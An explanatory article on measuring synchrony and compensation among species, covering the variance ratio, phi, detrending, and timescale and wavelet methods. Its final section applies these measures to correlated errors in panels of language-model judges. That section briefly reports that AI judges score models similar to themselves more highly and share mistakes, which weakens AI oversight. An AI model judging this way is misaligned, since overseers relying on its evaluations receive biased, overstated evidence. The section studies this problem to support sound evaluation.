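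Some of the remaining disagreement is about terms. Tredennick and colleagues describe any synchrony below 1 as a degree of compensatory dynamics, because species that respond differently to the environment make the community total steadier. All five grassland communities show compensation by this definition, which also includes statistical averaging, even though most of them fit the pattern that Houlahan's team found.

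### Synchrony across 18 streams

If the environment causes synchrony, we might expect synchrony to depend on how variable the environment is. Pignatelli and Dallas (2026), in *Community Synchrony in Aquatic Macroinvertebrates Is Unrelated to Environmental Variability*, looked for this relationship in 18 streams across the United States. They used samples of insects and other small invertebrates that field teams had collected three times a year between 2014 and 2022. They averaged the samples within each year and calculated φ for the 109 to 228 genera at each site.

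| Compared with φ across the 18 streams | Rank correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Variability of water temperature | −0.26 | 0.29 |
| Variability of stream flow | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Turnover of genera between years | 0.03 | 0.91 |

None of the correlations was significant. But with 18 streams, only a correlation stronger than about 0.47 in either direction would reach the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

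φ does not measure how strongly the environment affects a community. If every species' fluctuations double in size, the variance of the total and the square of the summed standard deviations both quadruple, so φ stays the same. φ depends on how similarly species respond and on how large their shared fluctuations are compared with their separate ones. A stable stream and a highly variable one can therefore have the same φ, even if the weather drives nearly all the changes in both.

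The paper's tests indicate that most of the communities were significantly synchronous, although it describes them as significantly asynchronous. In 16 of the 18 streams, φ was significantly higher than in shuffled records. The φ values look low because the streams have so many genera. One stream with 195 genera had a φ of only 0.08 but was still more synchronous than expected by chance. Full shuffling may exaggerate the significance, for the reasons given earlier, but the results don't support calling these communities asynchronous.

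Pignatelli and Dallas did find that shredders, which eat fallen leaves, and scrapers, which graze algae from stones, were less synchronous with the rest of the community than predators, gatherers and filter feeders. The timing of their food supplies might explain the difference, but the researchers had no data on food to test this.

The temperature measure may also have included the wrong kind of variation. It was the standard deviation of the whole temperature record, including the difference between summer and winter, whereas φ was calculated from yearly averages. A stream with hot summers and cold winters would count as highly variable even if every year were the same.

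## Separating trends and timescales

VR, φ and η each summarise a whole record in one number, so a single wet summer and decades of gradual change both affect the result. Two species can look compensatory because one is slowly spreading while the other declines, even if both do well in the same years. To separate these effects, ecologists either remove the slow trends or calculate synchrony separately for fast and slow fluctuations.

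### Two species drifting apart

In this invented eight-year record, species A gains two individuals a year and species B loses two. The weather also adds two individuals to each species in four of the years and removes two from each in the other four.

| Year | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 26 | 38 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| 4 | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| 5 | 16 | 14 | 30 |
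| 6 | 22 | 16 | 38 |
| 7 | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| 8 | 22 | 8 | 30 |

Each species has a variance of 25 and the total has a variance of 16, so VR is 16/50 = 0.32. The correlation between the species is −0.68. An ecologist would infer strong compensation from these figures, although the weather always affected both species in the same way.

Shared trends cause the opposite error. Plants that all increase after a fire will look synchronous even if their yearly ups and downs are unrelated.

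Jan Lepš and colleagues set out several remedies in 2019. One is to fit a straight line to each species' counts and analyse the lines and the deviations from them separately. Deviations from a least-squares line are uncorrelated with time, so the covariance splits exactly into two parts. Here the lines contribute −21 and the deviations +4, for an overall covariance of −17.

| Part of the record | Variance of total | Sum of species' variances | VR |
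|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Deviations from the trends | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Whole record | 16 | 50 | 0.32 |

The trends cancel completely (VR = 0) and the deviations are perfectly synchronous (VR = 2). The VR of the whole record is the average of these two values weighted by variance, and it is much closer to 0 because the trends account for 84% of the species' variance. The R function in *R/calc_sync.R* calculates a total variance ratio along with a trend part and a detrended part.

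### Three years at a time

A straight line is a poor description of a species that spreads quickly and then levels off. Lepš and colleagues' other main remedy avoids choosing a shape for the trend. It replaces the ordinary variance with the three-year local variance (T3), which M. O. Hill introduced in 1973 to study spatial patterns in vegetation:

**T3 = sum of (x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃)² over all runs of three successive years ÷ 6(n − 2),**

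where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the counts in the three years and n is the number of years in the record. The expression in brackets compares the middle year with the years on either side. If a species changes by a constant amount b each year, its counts are x, x + b and x + 2b, and the expression is x − 2(x + b) + (x + 2b) = 0. A steady trend therefore adds nothing to T3.

The divisor puts T3 on the same scale as an ordinary variance. If the years are independent and each has variance v, the bracketed term has variance v + 4v + v = 6v, and a record of n years contains n − 2 runs of three years.

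For species A, the six brackets are 4, 4, −8, 8, −4 and −4. Their squares add up to 192, so T3 is 192/36 = 5.33. Species B has the same six values because its trend cancels too. The total's brackets are twice as large, so its T3 is four times as large, or 21.33. Using T3 in place of each variance gives a VR of 21.33/10.67 = 2, the highest possible value for two equally variable species. Ecologists can modify φ and η in the same way.

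T3 does more than remove trends. Applying the formula to regular cycles shows how much of each one it keeps.

| Length of cycle | T3 as a percentage of the ordinary variance |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 267% |
| 3 years | 150% |
| 4 years | 67% |
| 6 years | 17% |
| 10 years | 2% |

T3 almost removes a ten-year climate cycle and gives more weight to fluctuations that reverse within two or three years. This suits a study of year-to-year changes, but it also gives more weight to counting errors that differ between years. If those errors affect all the species at once, T3 can increase apparent synchrony for reasons unrelated to the plants or animals.

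Yearly growth rates, which Tredennick and colleagues used for their grassland plants, also reduce the influence of trends. Calculating them requires logarithms, which are undefined when a species' abundance is zero. T3 can include species that are absent in some years.

### What detrending changed in plant data

In *Directional trends in species composition over time*, Valencia, de Bello and colleagues (2020) compared synchrony with and without T3 in 77 vegetation datasets, largely the same collection they used to study synchrony and species richness. Their main index was the weighted η.

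Detrending significantly raised synchrony in about 30 datasets, significantly lowered it in about ten, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also lowered the coefficient of variation of the community total in about 60 datasets, so slow changes had contributed to the total's variability in almost every dataset.

The increase in synchrony after detrending suggests that opposing trends, with some species spreading as others decline, often hide a shared response to good and bad years. Such trends may help explain why VR in these plots was barely above the level expected by chance. The increase therefore supports the finding that species mostly fluctuate together from year to year, although shared counting errors could account for part of the increase.

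Experiments accounted for many of the changes. In 38 datasets, researchers had altered some plots, for example by fertilising them or fencing out grazing animals, and left others under their usual management. Using T3 significantly changed measured synchrony in the altered plots of 21 datasets, but in the control plots of only ten.

In the altered plots, detrending tended to lower synchrony in short records and raise it in long ones. Valencia and colleagues suggest that this is because some species increase quickly after conditions change, while others decline slowly. In the first years, the clearest trends would all be upward and would exaggerate synchrony. After many years, the declines would also be clear, and the opposite trends would hide synchrony.

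Comparisons between datasets were more robust. Datasets with high average synchrony before detrending generally had high synchrony afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Synchrony was significantly associated with a more variable total in 58 datasets with detrending and 54 without. Rankings of plots within a dataset were less reliable. The rank correlation was above 0.5 in 44 datasets but below 0.1 in six, most of which consisted mainly or entirely of altered plots.

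Valencia and colleagues recommend reporting both the original and detrended indices because they measure different things. If warming causes some grasses to spread and others to decline, their total abundance may change little over decades, even though they all do badly in the same dry years. The detrended index measures their shared response to dry years, while the original index also reflects how some grasses gradually replace others.

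Sometimes the trend itself is of interest. In *From population trends to biodiversity changes*, Hébert, Fuster-Calvo and colleagues modelled fish living near the seabed off Newfoundland between 1981 and 2013, a period that included the cod collapse. They measured the long-term association between two species by multiplying the slopes of their trends, so two declining species have a positive association. They measured short-term associations from the correlations that remained after accounting for the trends.

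Cod made up over 30% of the community's biomass in 1981 and declined by a median of 8.4% a year. Cod, American plaice and several other common species were positively associated on both timescales. Detrending would have preserved their shared yearly fluctuations but removed the long decline that transformed the community.

### A variance ratio for each timescale

Zhao and colleagues (2020) split VR into many timescales instead of two parts. Their method uses Fourier analysis, which rewrites any evenly spaced record as a sum of regular waves. For a 20-year record, the waves complete one cycle in 20, 10, 6.7 years and so on, down to two years.

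The power spectrum of a species shows how much of its variance comes from each wave, and the cospectrum of two species does the same for their covariance. Waves of a given length contribute positively to the covariance if the two species' waves peak together, negatively if one peaks when the other is at its lowest, and nothing if the peaks are a quarter of a cycle apart. The values in the power spectrum add up exactly to the ordinary variance, and those in the cospectrum add up exactly to the ordinary covariance.

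The identity for the variance of a total therefore applies to each timescale separately:

**VR at one timescale = 1 + 2 × (sum of the cospectra) ÷ (sum of the power spectra),**

where both sums use only the entries for that timescale. A value above 1 indicates synchrony at that timescale and a value below 1 indicates compensation. To recover the ordinary VR, weight each value by the share of the species' summed variance at that timescale and add up the results.

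The five artificial populations mentioned earlier show why the weights matter. The three-year waves have an amplitude of 0.2 and the ten-year waves 0.6. A wave's variance is half its squared amplitude, so the variances are 0.02 and 0.18. If the record covers whole cycles, the three-year wave accounts for 10% of the variance and the ten-year wave for 90%.

| Timescale | Weight | VR at that timescale | Weight × VR |
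|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.1 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 years | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Both | 1.0 | | 1.06 |

The three-year waves are identical, so VR at that timescale has its highest possible value for five equally variable populations. The ten-year value can be calculated from the published overall figure of 1.064. Because the ten-year waves are much larger, even weak compensation between them offsets perfect synchrony between the three-year waves.

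T3 would give a VR of about 4.4 for the same populations because it nearly eliminates the ten-year waves. Both figures are correct. The ordinary VR of 1.06 describes how much the total varies, while 4.4 mainly describes what happens over two or three years.

The compensation at ten years in this example is due to chance. Zhao and colleagues gave each ten-year wave a random starting point, so the populations are unrelated at that timescale. Five equal waves with random starting points have a VR of 1 on average, but the VR is 0.63 or lower more than 40% of the time. A low value at a single timescale is therefore weak evidence of compensation.

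To reduce this noise, Zhao and colleagues combined the timescales into two bands, shorter than four years and four years or longer. In the shorter cycles, a low year tends to follow a high one, while in the longer cycles neighbouring years tend to be alike.

Zhao and colleagues' R package, tsvr, can analyse records with more than about ten evenly spaced dates, but short records contain few slow waves. An 11-year record has only two in the longer band, with periods of 11 and 5.5 years. The method also cannot distinguish a lasting trend from a cycle more than about twice as long as the record. Zhao and colleagues did not detrend their data, so any trends contribute to the results for the longer band.

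There is no equally simple version for φ, because the standard deviations in its denominator, unlike variances, do not add up across timescales. Zhao and colleagues tried to extend their method to φ and judged the result unsatisfactory for real data.

### Yearly counts and moving averages

VR from yearly counts averages synchrony over all cycles of two years or longer. It cannot measure synchrony at the one-year timescale, because detecting a cycle requires at least two observations per cycle, one high and one low.

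A survey done every June can't detect a cycle that takes exactly one year, because it always catches the cycle at the same point. Other fast cycles can look slower than they are. If a population peaks every 15 months, yearly counts will show a five-year cycle.

Averaging the counts over several years does not isolate a timescale either. A moving average replaces each count with the mean of a few neighbouring years, which smooths out fast fluctuations but keeps all the slower ones. Taking three-year moving averages of the five artificial populations to study the three-year timescale would remove the perfectly synchronous three-year waves, because any three successive points on such a wave average to zero. The resulting VR of 0.63 would describe only the ten-year waves.

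### Six grasslands in the United States

Zhao and colleagues applied their method to six of the nine grassland sites that Hallett and colleagues had studied. They used records of 11 to 30 years from 150 plots where researchers had not altered the conditions. The ordinary VR ranged from 0.08 to 1.98 and was below 1 in 73% of the plots.

The species fluctuated more on long timescales than on short ones at all six sites. The community total did too, except at Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan, where compensation left no clear difference between the timescales.

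| Site | VR, long compared with short timescales | Variability of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Jasper Ridge, California | Lower | Greater on long timescales |
| Kellogg, Michigan | Lower | Similar on both |
| Hays and Konza, Kansas; Jornada and Sevilleta, New Mexico | No significant difference | Greater on long timescales |

At Jasper Ridge and Kellogg, VR was mostly below 1 on both timescales and lower on the long one. At Kellogg, the lower long-timescale VR was enough to cancel the species' larger slow fluctuations. At Jasper Ridge, where the slow fluctuations were even larger, it only reduced their effect on the total.

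No site as a whole was clearly synchronous in one timescale band and clearly compensatory in the other, but some plots were. In one plot at Jasper Ridge, the ordinary VR was 0.46, although the species were synchronous on short timescales and compensatory on long ones.

To check whether such differences could arise by chance, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the years 1,000 times, keeping each year's values for all species together. This removes only the order of the years and leaves the covariances and the overall VR unchanged. Significant differences between the bands were substantially more common than false positives could explain at Jasper Ridge and Jornada, but not at the other four sites.

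Zhao and colleagues' possible causes of the slow compensation include climate cycles that last a decade or more, and limited space combined with the gradual replacement of some species by others. Such replacement would create the opposing trends that Valencia's team removed with T3. But trends cannot easily explain all the compensation in these grasslands, because VR was usually below 1 on short timescales too at Jasper Ridge and Kellogg.

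### Why slow changes dominate the ordinary ratio

*The long and the short of it* (Shoemaker, Hallett and colleagues, 2022) used simulations to study why synchrony differs between timescales. It first simulated two competing species that responded in the same way to a fast-changing outside influence and in opposite ways to a slow-changing one. The species were strongly synchronous on short timescales and strongly compensatory on long ones, but the ordinary variance ratio (VR) mostly reflected the slow compensation.

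Shoemaker and colleagues describe this as a bias towards long-term drivers. The ratio gives the most weight to the timescales on which species vary most, and populations have more time to respond to a slow change. In the competition model described earlier, when a species grows alone with a maximum growth rate of 0.5, a ten-year weather cycle produces about four times as much variance as an equally strong three-year cycle. Longer records also include slower changes that short ones miss.

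VR correctly measures how covariances affect the variance of the total, and slow changes contribute more to that variance. Their greater weight is misleading only if a researcher treats VR as a summary of how similarly species respond to every influence.

The simulations also produced compensation between species with the same preferences. A slow-growing species may still be recovering from one bad period when the next begins to reduce its faster-growing competitor. The covariance is negative once the slower species' response lags by more than a quarter of a cycle. In another simulation, one species responded to the climate only above a threshold. Competition produced slow compensation at first, but as the climate warmed, conditions exceeded the threshold more often and the two species became synchronous.

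Dispersal can carry such patterns from place to place, so a plot can show compensation that began elsewhere. Shoemaker and colleagues simulated two habitat patches, one where a fast influence synchronized the species and one where a slow influence caused compensation. When individuals moved between the patches, both patterns appeared in both.

They looked for two of these mechanisms at Jasper Ridge, where gophers destroy the vegetation in small patches, using records from 1983 to 2019 for 216 quadrats, each half a metre square. They first compared two annual wildflowers, *Plantago erecta* and *Microseris douglasii*. Both should suffer when a gopher digs up the ground, but *Plantago* does better in dry years, while *Microseris* shows no clear response to rainfall. They then compared *Plantago* with a perennial grass, *Elymus glaucus*, which recovers from gophers more slowly.

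In both pairs, the species were synchronous on short timescales and compensatory on long ones, as predicted. However, the average ratios were fairly close to 1. The researchers had also selected periods that began with gopher damage, and a shared crash near the start of every record makes some synchrony likely. The results show that the mechanisms can operate in a real grassland, but not how common they are.

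Competition alone can also increase synchrony over short timescales while reducing it over long ones, according to *Short time series obscure compensatory dynamics in ecological communities* (Luo, Hallett and colleagues, 2025).

The competition model shows how this can happen. Suppose the two species have a maximum growth rate of 0.5, a competition strength (β) of 0.5 and unrelated responses to the weather. Without competition, VR would be 1 on every timescale. With competition, small fluctuations give these values:

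| Timescale | VR |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.20 |
| 4 years | 1.15 |
| 10 years | 0.88 |
| 20 years | 0.54 |
| 50 years | 0.27 |

A crowded year slows the growth of both species, which makes their short-term changes in abundance more similar. But if one species displaces some of the other, the balance between them returns only slowly, so opposite changes in abundance can build up over decades.

In this model, the ordinary VR would be about 0.92 for a seven-year record, 0.74 for a 20-year record and 0.58 for a very long one. The slow opposite movements look like weak trends in a short record, and they affect VR fully only when the record is long enough to contain many of them. The median record length in the review that Buckley and colleagues cited was seven years, and a VR of 0.92 from a record that short would be indistinguishable from independence.

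Luo and colleagues found an even larger effect in their model communities. In short time series, synchrony rose with competition and the number of species, but in long ones it fell with both. Their analysis of more than 2,000 records of plant communities supported these predictions.

Positive covariance does not necessarily mean weak competition, because a survey may have been too short to show the compensation that competition causes. Synchrony may also decline as records grow longer for reasons other than competition. If warming or a change in grazing caused some species to increase while others declined, the effect would be much the same.

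### Wavelets and plankton

Fourier analysis treats each wave as equally strong throughout a record. It can show that species compensated on a five-year timescale, but not that they did so only after a change in management. Wavelets can show when the compensation occurred, because each one covers a limited stretch of time. Keitt and Fischer used wavelets in 2006 to detect community dynamics at particular scales. Zhao and colleagues later developed their method for shorter records.

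For each species, date and timescale, the wavelet calculation gives the size of the fluctuation and its position in the cycle. The wavelet modulus ratio, which Vasseur and colleagues applied to their lakes, uses both values to compare the community's fluctuations with those of its species. Barraquand and colleagues explain that the ratio averages over nearby dates, giving the most weight to the closest.

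| | VR at each timescale | Wavelet modulus ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Value if species are perfectly synchronous | At most the number of species | 1 |
| Value if species are independent | 1 on average | Depends on the number of species and how unequally they fluctuate |
| Shows changes during the record | No | Yes |
| Averages back to the ordinary VR | Yes | No |
| Data needed | More than about ten dates | A long record |

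In the five-population example, the modulus ratio would be 1 at a timescale of three years and about 0.35 at ten. Five independent waves of equal size would average about 0.40, so the ten-year value does not by itself show strong compensation. Like φ, the ratio needs to be compared with a null model.

Plankton are well suited to wavelet analysis because they go through many generations a year and researchers can sample them often. Zhao and colleagues summarise two studies with contrasting results. In Lake Constance, Vasseur and colleagues (2005) found that algae were compensatory on timescales shorter than a year, because of grazing and competition for nutrients, and synchronous on most other timescales. In experimental ponds, Downing and colleagues (2008) found that zooplankton were synchronous on timescales of about 10 days but compensatory at about 80 days.

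Both studies found compensation at timescales shorter than a year, which yearly samples could not have detected. Compensation was slower than synchrony in the ponds but faster than most of the synchrony in Lake Constance, so it does not always occur at the slowest timescales. An 80-day cycle is slow for a small crustacean that may live only a few weeks, but very fast for a perennial grass. Comparing timescales between groups of organisms therefore makes more sense in generations than in days or years.

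### Birds within and between groups

Synchrony also depends on which species researchers add together. If a community consists of several groups, VR is the product of two simpler ratios:

VR = (variance of total ÷ sum of the groups' variances) × (sum of the groups' variances ÷ sum of the species' variances).

The first ratio treats each group as if it were a single species. The second measures synchrony within the groups. Suppose there are two groups of ten equally variable species, with correlations of 0.3 within each group and −0.1 between them. The ratio is 0.73 between groups and 3.7 within them, and the community's VR is their product, 2.7. An ecologist who calculated only the community's VR would see strong synchrony and miss the opposition between the groups.

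Barraquand's team looked for this pattern at the French reserve, where waterfowl and waders prefer different water levels. They compared 26 wader species with 17 waterfowl species, and also two sets of close relatives, dabbling ducks and small sandpipers. They calculated η separately for the cold season, from November to February, and the warm season, from May to August. The managers lowered the water level in 2006, so the team also analysed the years before and after that change.

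Within each group, η was mostly positive and never significantly negative. Between waders and waterfowl, it was positive in the warm season and negative in the cold season. The cold-season value was negative both before and after 2006, but not statistically significant in either period. With only two groups, η is a single correlation and the test has little power, so this is no more than a hint of compensation.

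The team attributes this to a shortage of space in winter, when migrants arrive and hunting makes the surrounding area dangerous. The reserve covers only 120 hectares, so an increase in one group may leave less room for the other. If so, compensation in the reserve mainly reflects where birds choose to settle rather than births and deaths in the wider population. Ducks and sandpipers showed no clear relationship in winter, which suggests that grouping birds by ecological role may reveal more than grouping them by ancestry.

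The wavelet results showed possible compensation within waders and waterfowl at timescales of about five years and, in occasional episodes after 2006, about two to four months. Synchrony predominated at most other timescales. Besides comparing dissimilar groups, Barraquand and colleagues therefore recommend looking for compensation over periods longer than the cycle of the main outside influence, which here lasts a year. Other ecologists have instead recommended comparing closely related species over periods too short for the seasons to synchronize them. Findings from Lake Constance support looking at shorter periods for algae, but doing so revealed little compensation at the reserve.

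Great cormorants compete with little egrets and grey herons for roosting sites, so Barraquand and colleagues used these birds to test for compensation between known competitors. They compared the cormorants with the egrets and herons combined. Yearly η showed no compensation, and the wavelets showed synchrony at timescales of a year or less. Consistent compensation appeared only at about eight years. The 35-year record was long enough for about four such cycles, and the team thinks a slow shift in the balance between the birds probably caused the result.

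## Measuring whether AI systems fail on the same items

Developers often combine several AI systems so that one may succeed where another fails. For example, several language models (AI systems that read and write text) may vote on an answer, or one may check another's work. The benefit depends on whether the systems fail on different items, much as a steady community total depends on species having different bad years. The results form the same kind of table, with systems in place of species and items in place of years, so VR and φ apply without modification.

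### From species and years to systems and items

AI systems take the place of species, and test items, such as exam questions or programming tasks, take the place of years. Each entry is 1 if the system fails the item and 0 if it succeeds. Here are invented results for three systems.

| Item | X | Y | Z | Number failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
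| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 to 8 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system fails on two of the eight items, so its error rate p is 0.25 and its variance, p(1 − p), is 0.1875. VR takes Schluter's presence–absence form, with failures in place of presences:

**VR = variance of the number of systems failing per item ÷ sum of p(1 − p) over all systems.**

The number failing has a variance of 0.9375 and the three systems' variances add up to 0.5625, so VR is 1.67.

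The pairwise error correlation of two systems is the correlation between their columns. X and Y both fail on one item in 8, while independent systems with the same error rates would both fail on one in 16. The error correlation between X and Y is 1/3, as it is for the other two pairs.

Test items have no natural order, so the autocorrelation that complicates ecological tests doesn't arise. Benchmarks (standard sets of test items) are much longer than most ecological records. With 1,000 items, 90% of the variance ratios for independent systems would lie between about 0.93 and 1.07. Hard items can still raise the variance ratio well above that range, just as drought years can in ecological data.

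The choice of items also affects VR, because items that no system fails on can raise it, as empty samples do in ecology. Without items 5 to 8, VR would fall from 1.67 to 1.

### The effective number of systems

Suppose k systems all have the error rate p, and let v = p(1 − p). The number of systems failing on an item has variance VR × kv, so the share failing has variance VR × v/k. For m independent systems with the same error rate, the share would have variance v/m. These variances are equal when m = k/VR, so k correlated systems provide as much information about the average error rate as k/VR independent ones.

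As for equally variable species, VR is 1 + (k − 1)ρ and φ is VR/k, where ρ is now the average pairwise error correlation. Therefore

**effective number of systems = k/VR = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 1/φ.**

The three invented systems have a φ of 0.56 and an effective number of 1.8. The link between φ and the effective number follows arithmetically from their definitions and is not a finding of the AI papers discussed here. Those papers take the version with ρ from survey statistics, where statisticians use it to allow for similar answers from people in the same group.

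Adding systems cannot raise the effective number of independent systems above 1/ρ if the average correlation, ρ, stays the same. At a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 systems count as fewer than two independent ones.

The three expressions give slightly different results when error rates are unequal. Suppose one system fails on 5% of items and a weaker one fails on those items plus another 25% of items. Their correlation is only 0.35, because columns with different numbers of ones cannot match perfectly. The expressions give effective numbers of 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4, and it cannot be inferred from any of these that the weaker system could never correct the stronger one.

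### Panels of language models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models as judges on 1,000 items. Each item had two sentences, and the judge decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the most common choice among 100 human annotators. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024 or 2025.

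The nine judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, close enough for the formulas to agree well. The average pairwise error correlation was 0.391, so VR was about 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.13, and the effective number of judges was 9/4.13 = 2.18. Their variances add up to 1.97, so the number of judges failing per item had a standard deviation of about 2.9, twice the 1.4 expected from independent judges.

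All nine judges failed on 51 items. If they had failed independently, their error rates would predict 0.04 such items. All nine succeeded on 290 items, against about 29 expected. However, 36 of the 51 shared failures were on the third of items where human annotators disagreed most, so some may reflect a doubtful reference answer more than a clear mistake.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. Correlations between models from the same company averaged only about 0.05 higher than those for other pairs. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lowest, 0.16, was between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. Rewording the instructions barely changed the effective number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. On three other datasets, the effective number ranged from 1.99 to 2.48.

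*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on picking the better of two responses. Its main panel of ten judges paired each of five small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with two styles of instruction. A second panel consisted of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Judges | Average pairwise error correlation | VR | Effective number |
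|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues' small models | 10 | 0.21 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues' advanced models | 3 | 0.56 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The three advanced models were right on 91% to 93% of the 400 items but shared more of their remaining errors. They made the same error at 7.7 times the rate expected under independence, which is consistent with two models failing at once. Each model made only around 30 errors, so the correlation is uncertain (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68).

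Wrong reference answers could also account for much of the correlation. They act like an observer who miscounts every species at once, because every system that gives the right answer is marked wrong on the same item. Suppose 5% of the reference answers were wrong and the models otherwise failed independently on about 3% of items. Their measured error rate would be 8% and their correlation about 0.56, the same as the published values. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing up to 10% of all labels at random, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they tested this on the ten small-model judges, which failed on more than a third of the items, and a few wrong labels matter much less among so many genuine errors.

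VR also affects comparisons between AI systems. A researcher might ask ten judges to compare two systems' responses to 100 prompts and treat the results as 1,000 separate votes. This understates the variance of the average vote by a factor equal to VR, which was 2.85 for the small-model panel. In one set of simulated 100-item comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found that counting votes this way produced a significant result in 79% of cases, compared with 52% when they treated each prompt as a single observation.

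A higher effective number doesn't guarantee a more accurate vote. Adding five small models to a panel of six advanced ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a majority vote among just GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 93.3% accurate, with an effective number of 1.4.

### Similar votes without similar failures

The effective number measures shared failure only if the table contains failures. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) asked five small language models whether each of 63,529 Linux software packages was relevant to cryptography. They used versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3, GPT4All and DeepSeek R1 that could run on local machines. All five families date from 2023 to early 2025.

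The number of models voting "relevant" had a variance of 1.17. Independent models with the same average voting rate would have had a variance of 0.378. VR is therefore 1.17/0.378 = 3.1 and the effective number is 5/3.1 = 1.6, matching the published value. (The independent figure assumes that all five models voted "relevant" equally often. If they did not, the true VR is slightly higher.)

This calculation used votes, so it also counts agreement on correct answers. Suppose 5% of packages are relevant, and each model identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 4% of the others. If the models' mistakes are independent among both the relevant and the irrelevant packages, their votes still have a correlation of 0.46 because most votes are correct, while their errors have a correlation below 0.01. An ecologist would make a similar mistake by treating a shared response to the seasons as a shared response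 to bad years.

Hirsch and colleagues checked a sample of 390 packages by hand to get correct answers. The majority vote was at first 73% accurate, compared with 76% for the best single model. After they improved the instructions for each model, the vote matched the best model's accuracy of 85% and found more of the relevant packages.

### Measures that compare the wrong answers

Pairwise error correlation measures whether two systems fail on the same items, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. Kohli's judges were all wrong on 51 items. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of these and disagreed on the other 22. They were unanimous on 319 items in total, including 290 that they all got right. A majority vote fails whenever all the judges are wrong, but when they disagree, a user can at least see that the answer may be wrong.

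In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. This measure and the correlation can give opposite results, as two invented pairs of models show. Every model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong.

| | Questions both get wrong | Same wrong answer | Pairwise error correlation | Agreement when both err |
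|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Second pair | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The two systems in the first pair fail on the same items no more often than expected by chance, but when both fail, they always give the same wrong answer. The systems in the second pair always fail on the same items, but their wrong answers always differ from each other.

Kim and colleagues used results from two public leaderboards, which list models' scores on standard tests. The models were from 2024 or earlier.

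| | Helm leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement when both models err | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs above that level | 97.5% | 100% |

The expected figure is 33% for Helm because each question has three wrong options. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine.

More accurate models agreed more often. On Helm, a regression predicted 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, accuracy mattered less, and sharing a company or a basic design added seven or eight points.

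The measure assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A strong model may avoid obvious mistakes and fail mainly on questions with one very plausible wrong option. Two strong models would then give the same wrong answer more often, even if they had little else in common.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that uses all answers and adjusts for accuracy. Two unrelated models will both succeed or both fail on 82% of items if each is right 90% of the time, and on 50% of items if each is right half the time. An earlier measure, error consistency, subtracts this chance level from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest value that difference could take. When two systems have the same error rate, error consistency equals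 their pairwise error correlation.

Goel's team extended error consistency to the answers themselves and called the result chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

**CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).**

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. It uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each model were right as often as in the real data and spread its errors evenly over the wrong options.

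For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer on 80%. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%. CAPA is then (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both question sets. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty alone does not explain the trend. This finding is not fully independent of Kim's, because both teams used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

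Both studies also found that shared mistakes bias AI judges. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake itself. Goel's nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy.

Another approach estimates how tempting each wrong answer is. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) calculated the chance level for each pair among 38 models from how often the other 36 chose the same wrong answers. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.6. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for those with the least similar. Some agreement therefore remained after this correction, but it was modest on this scale.

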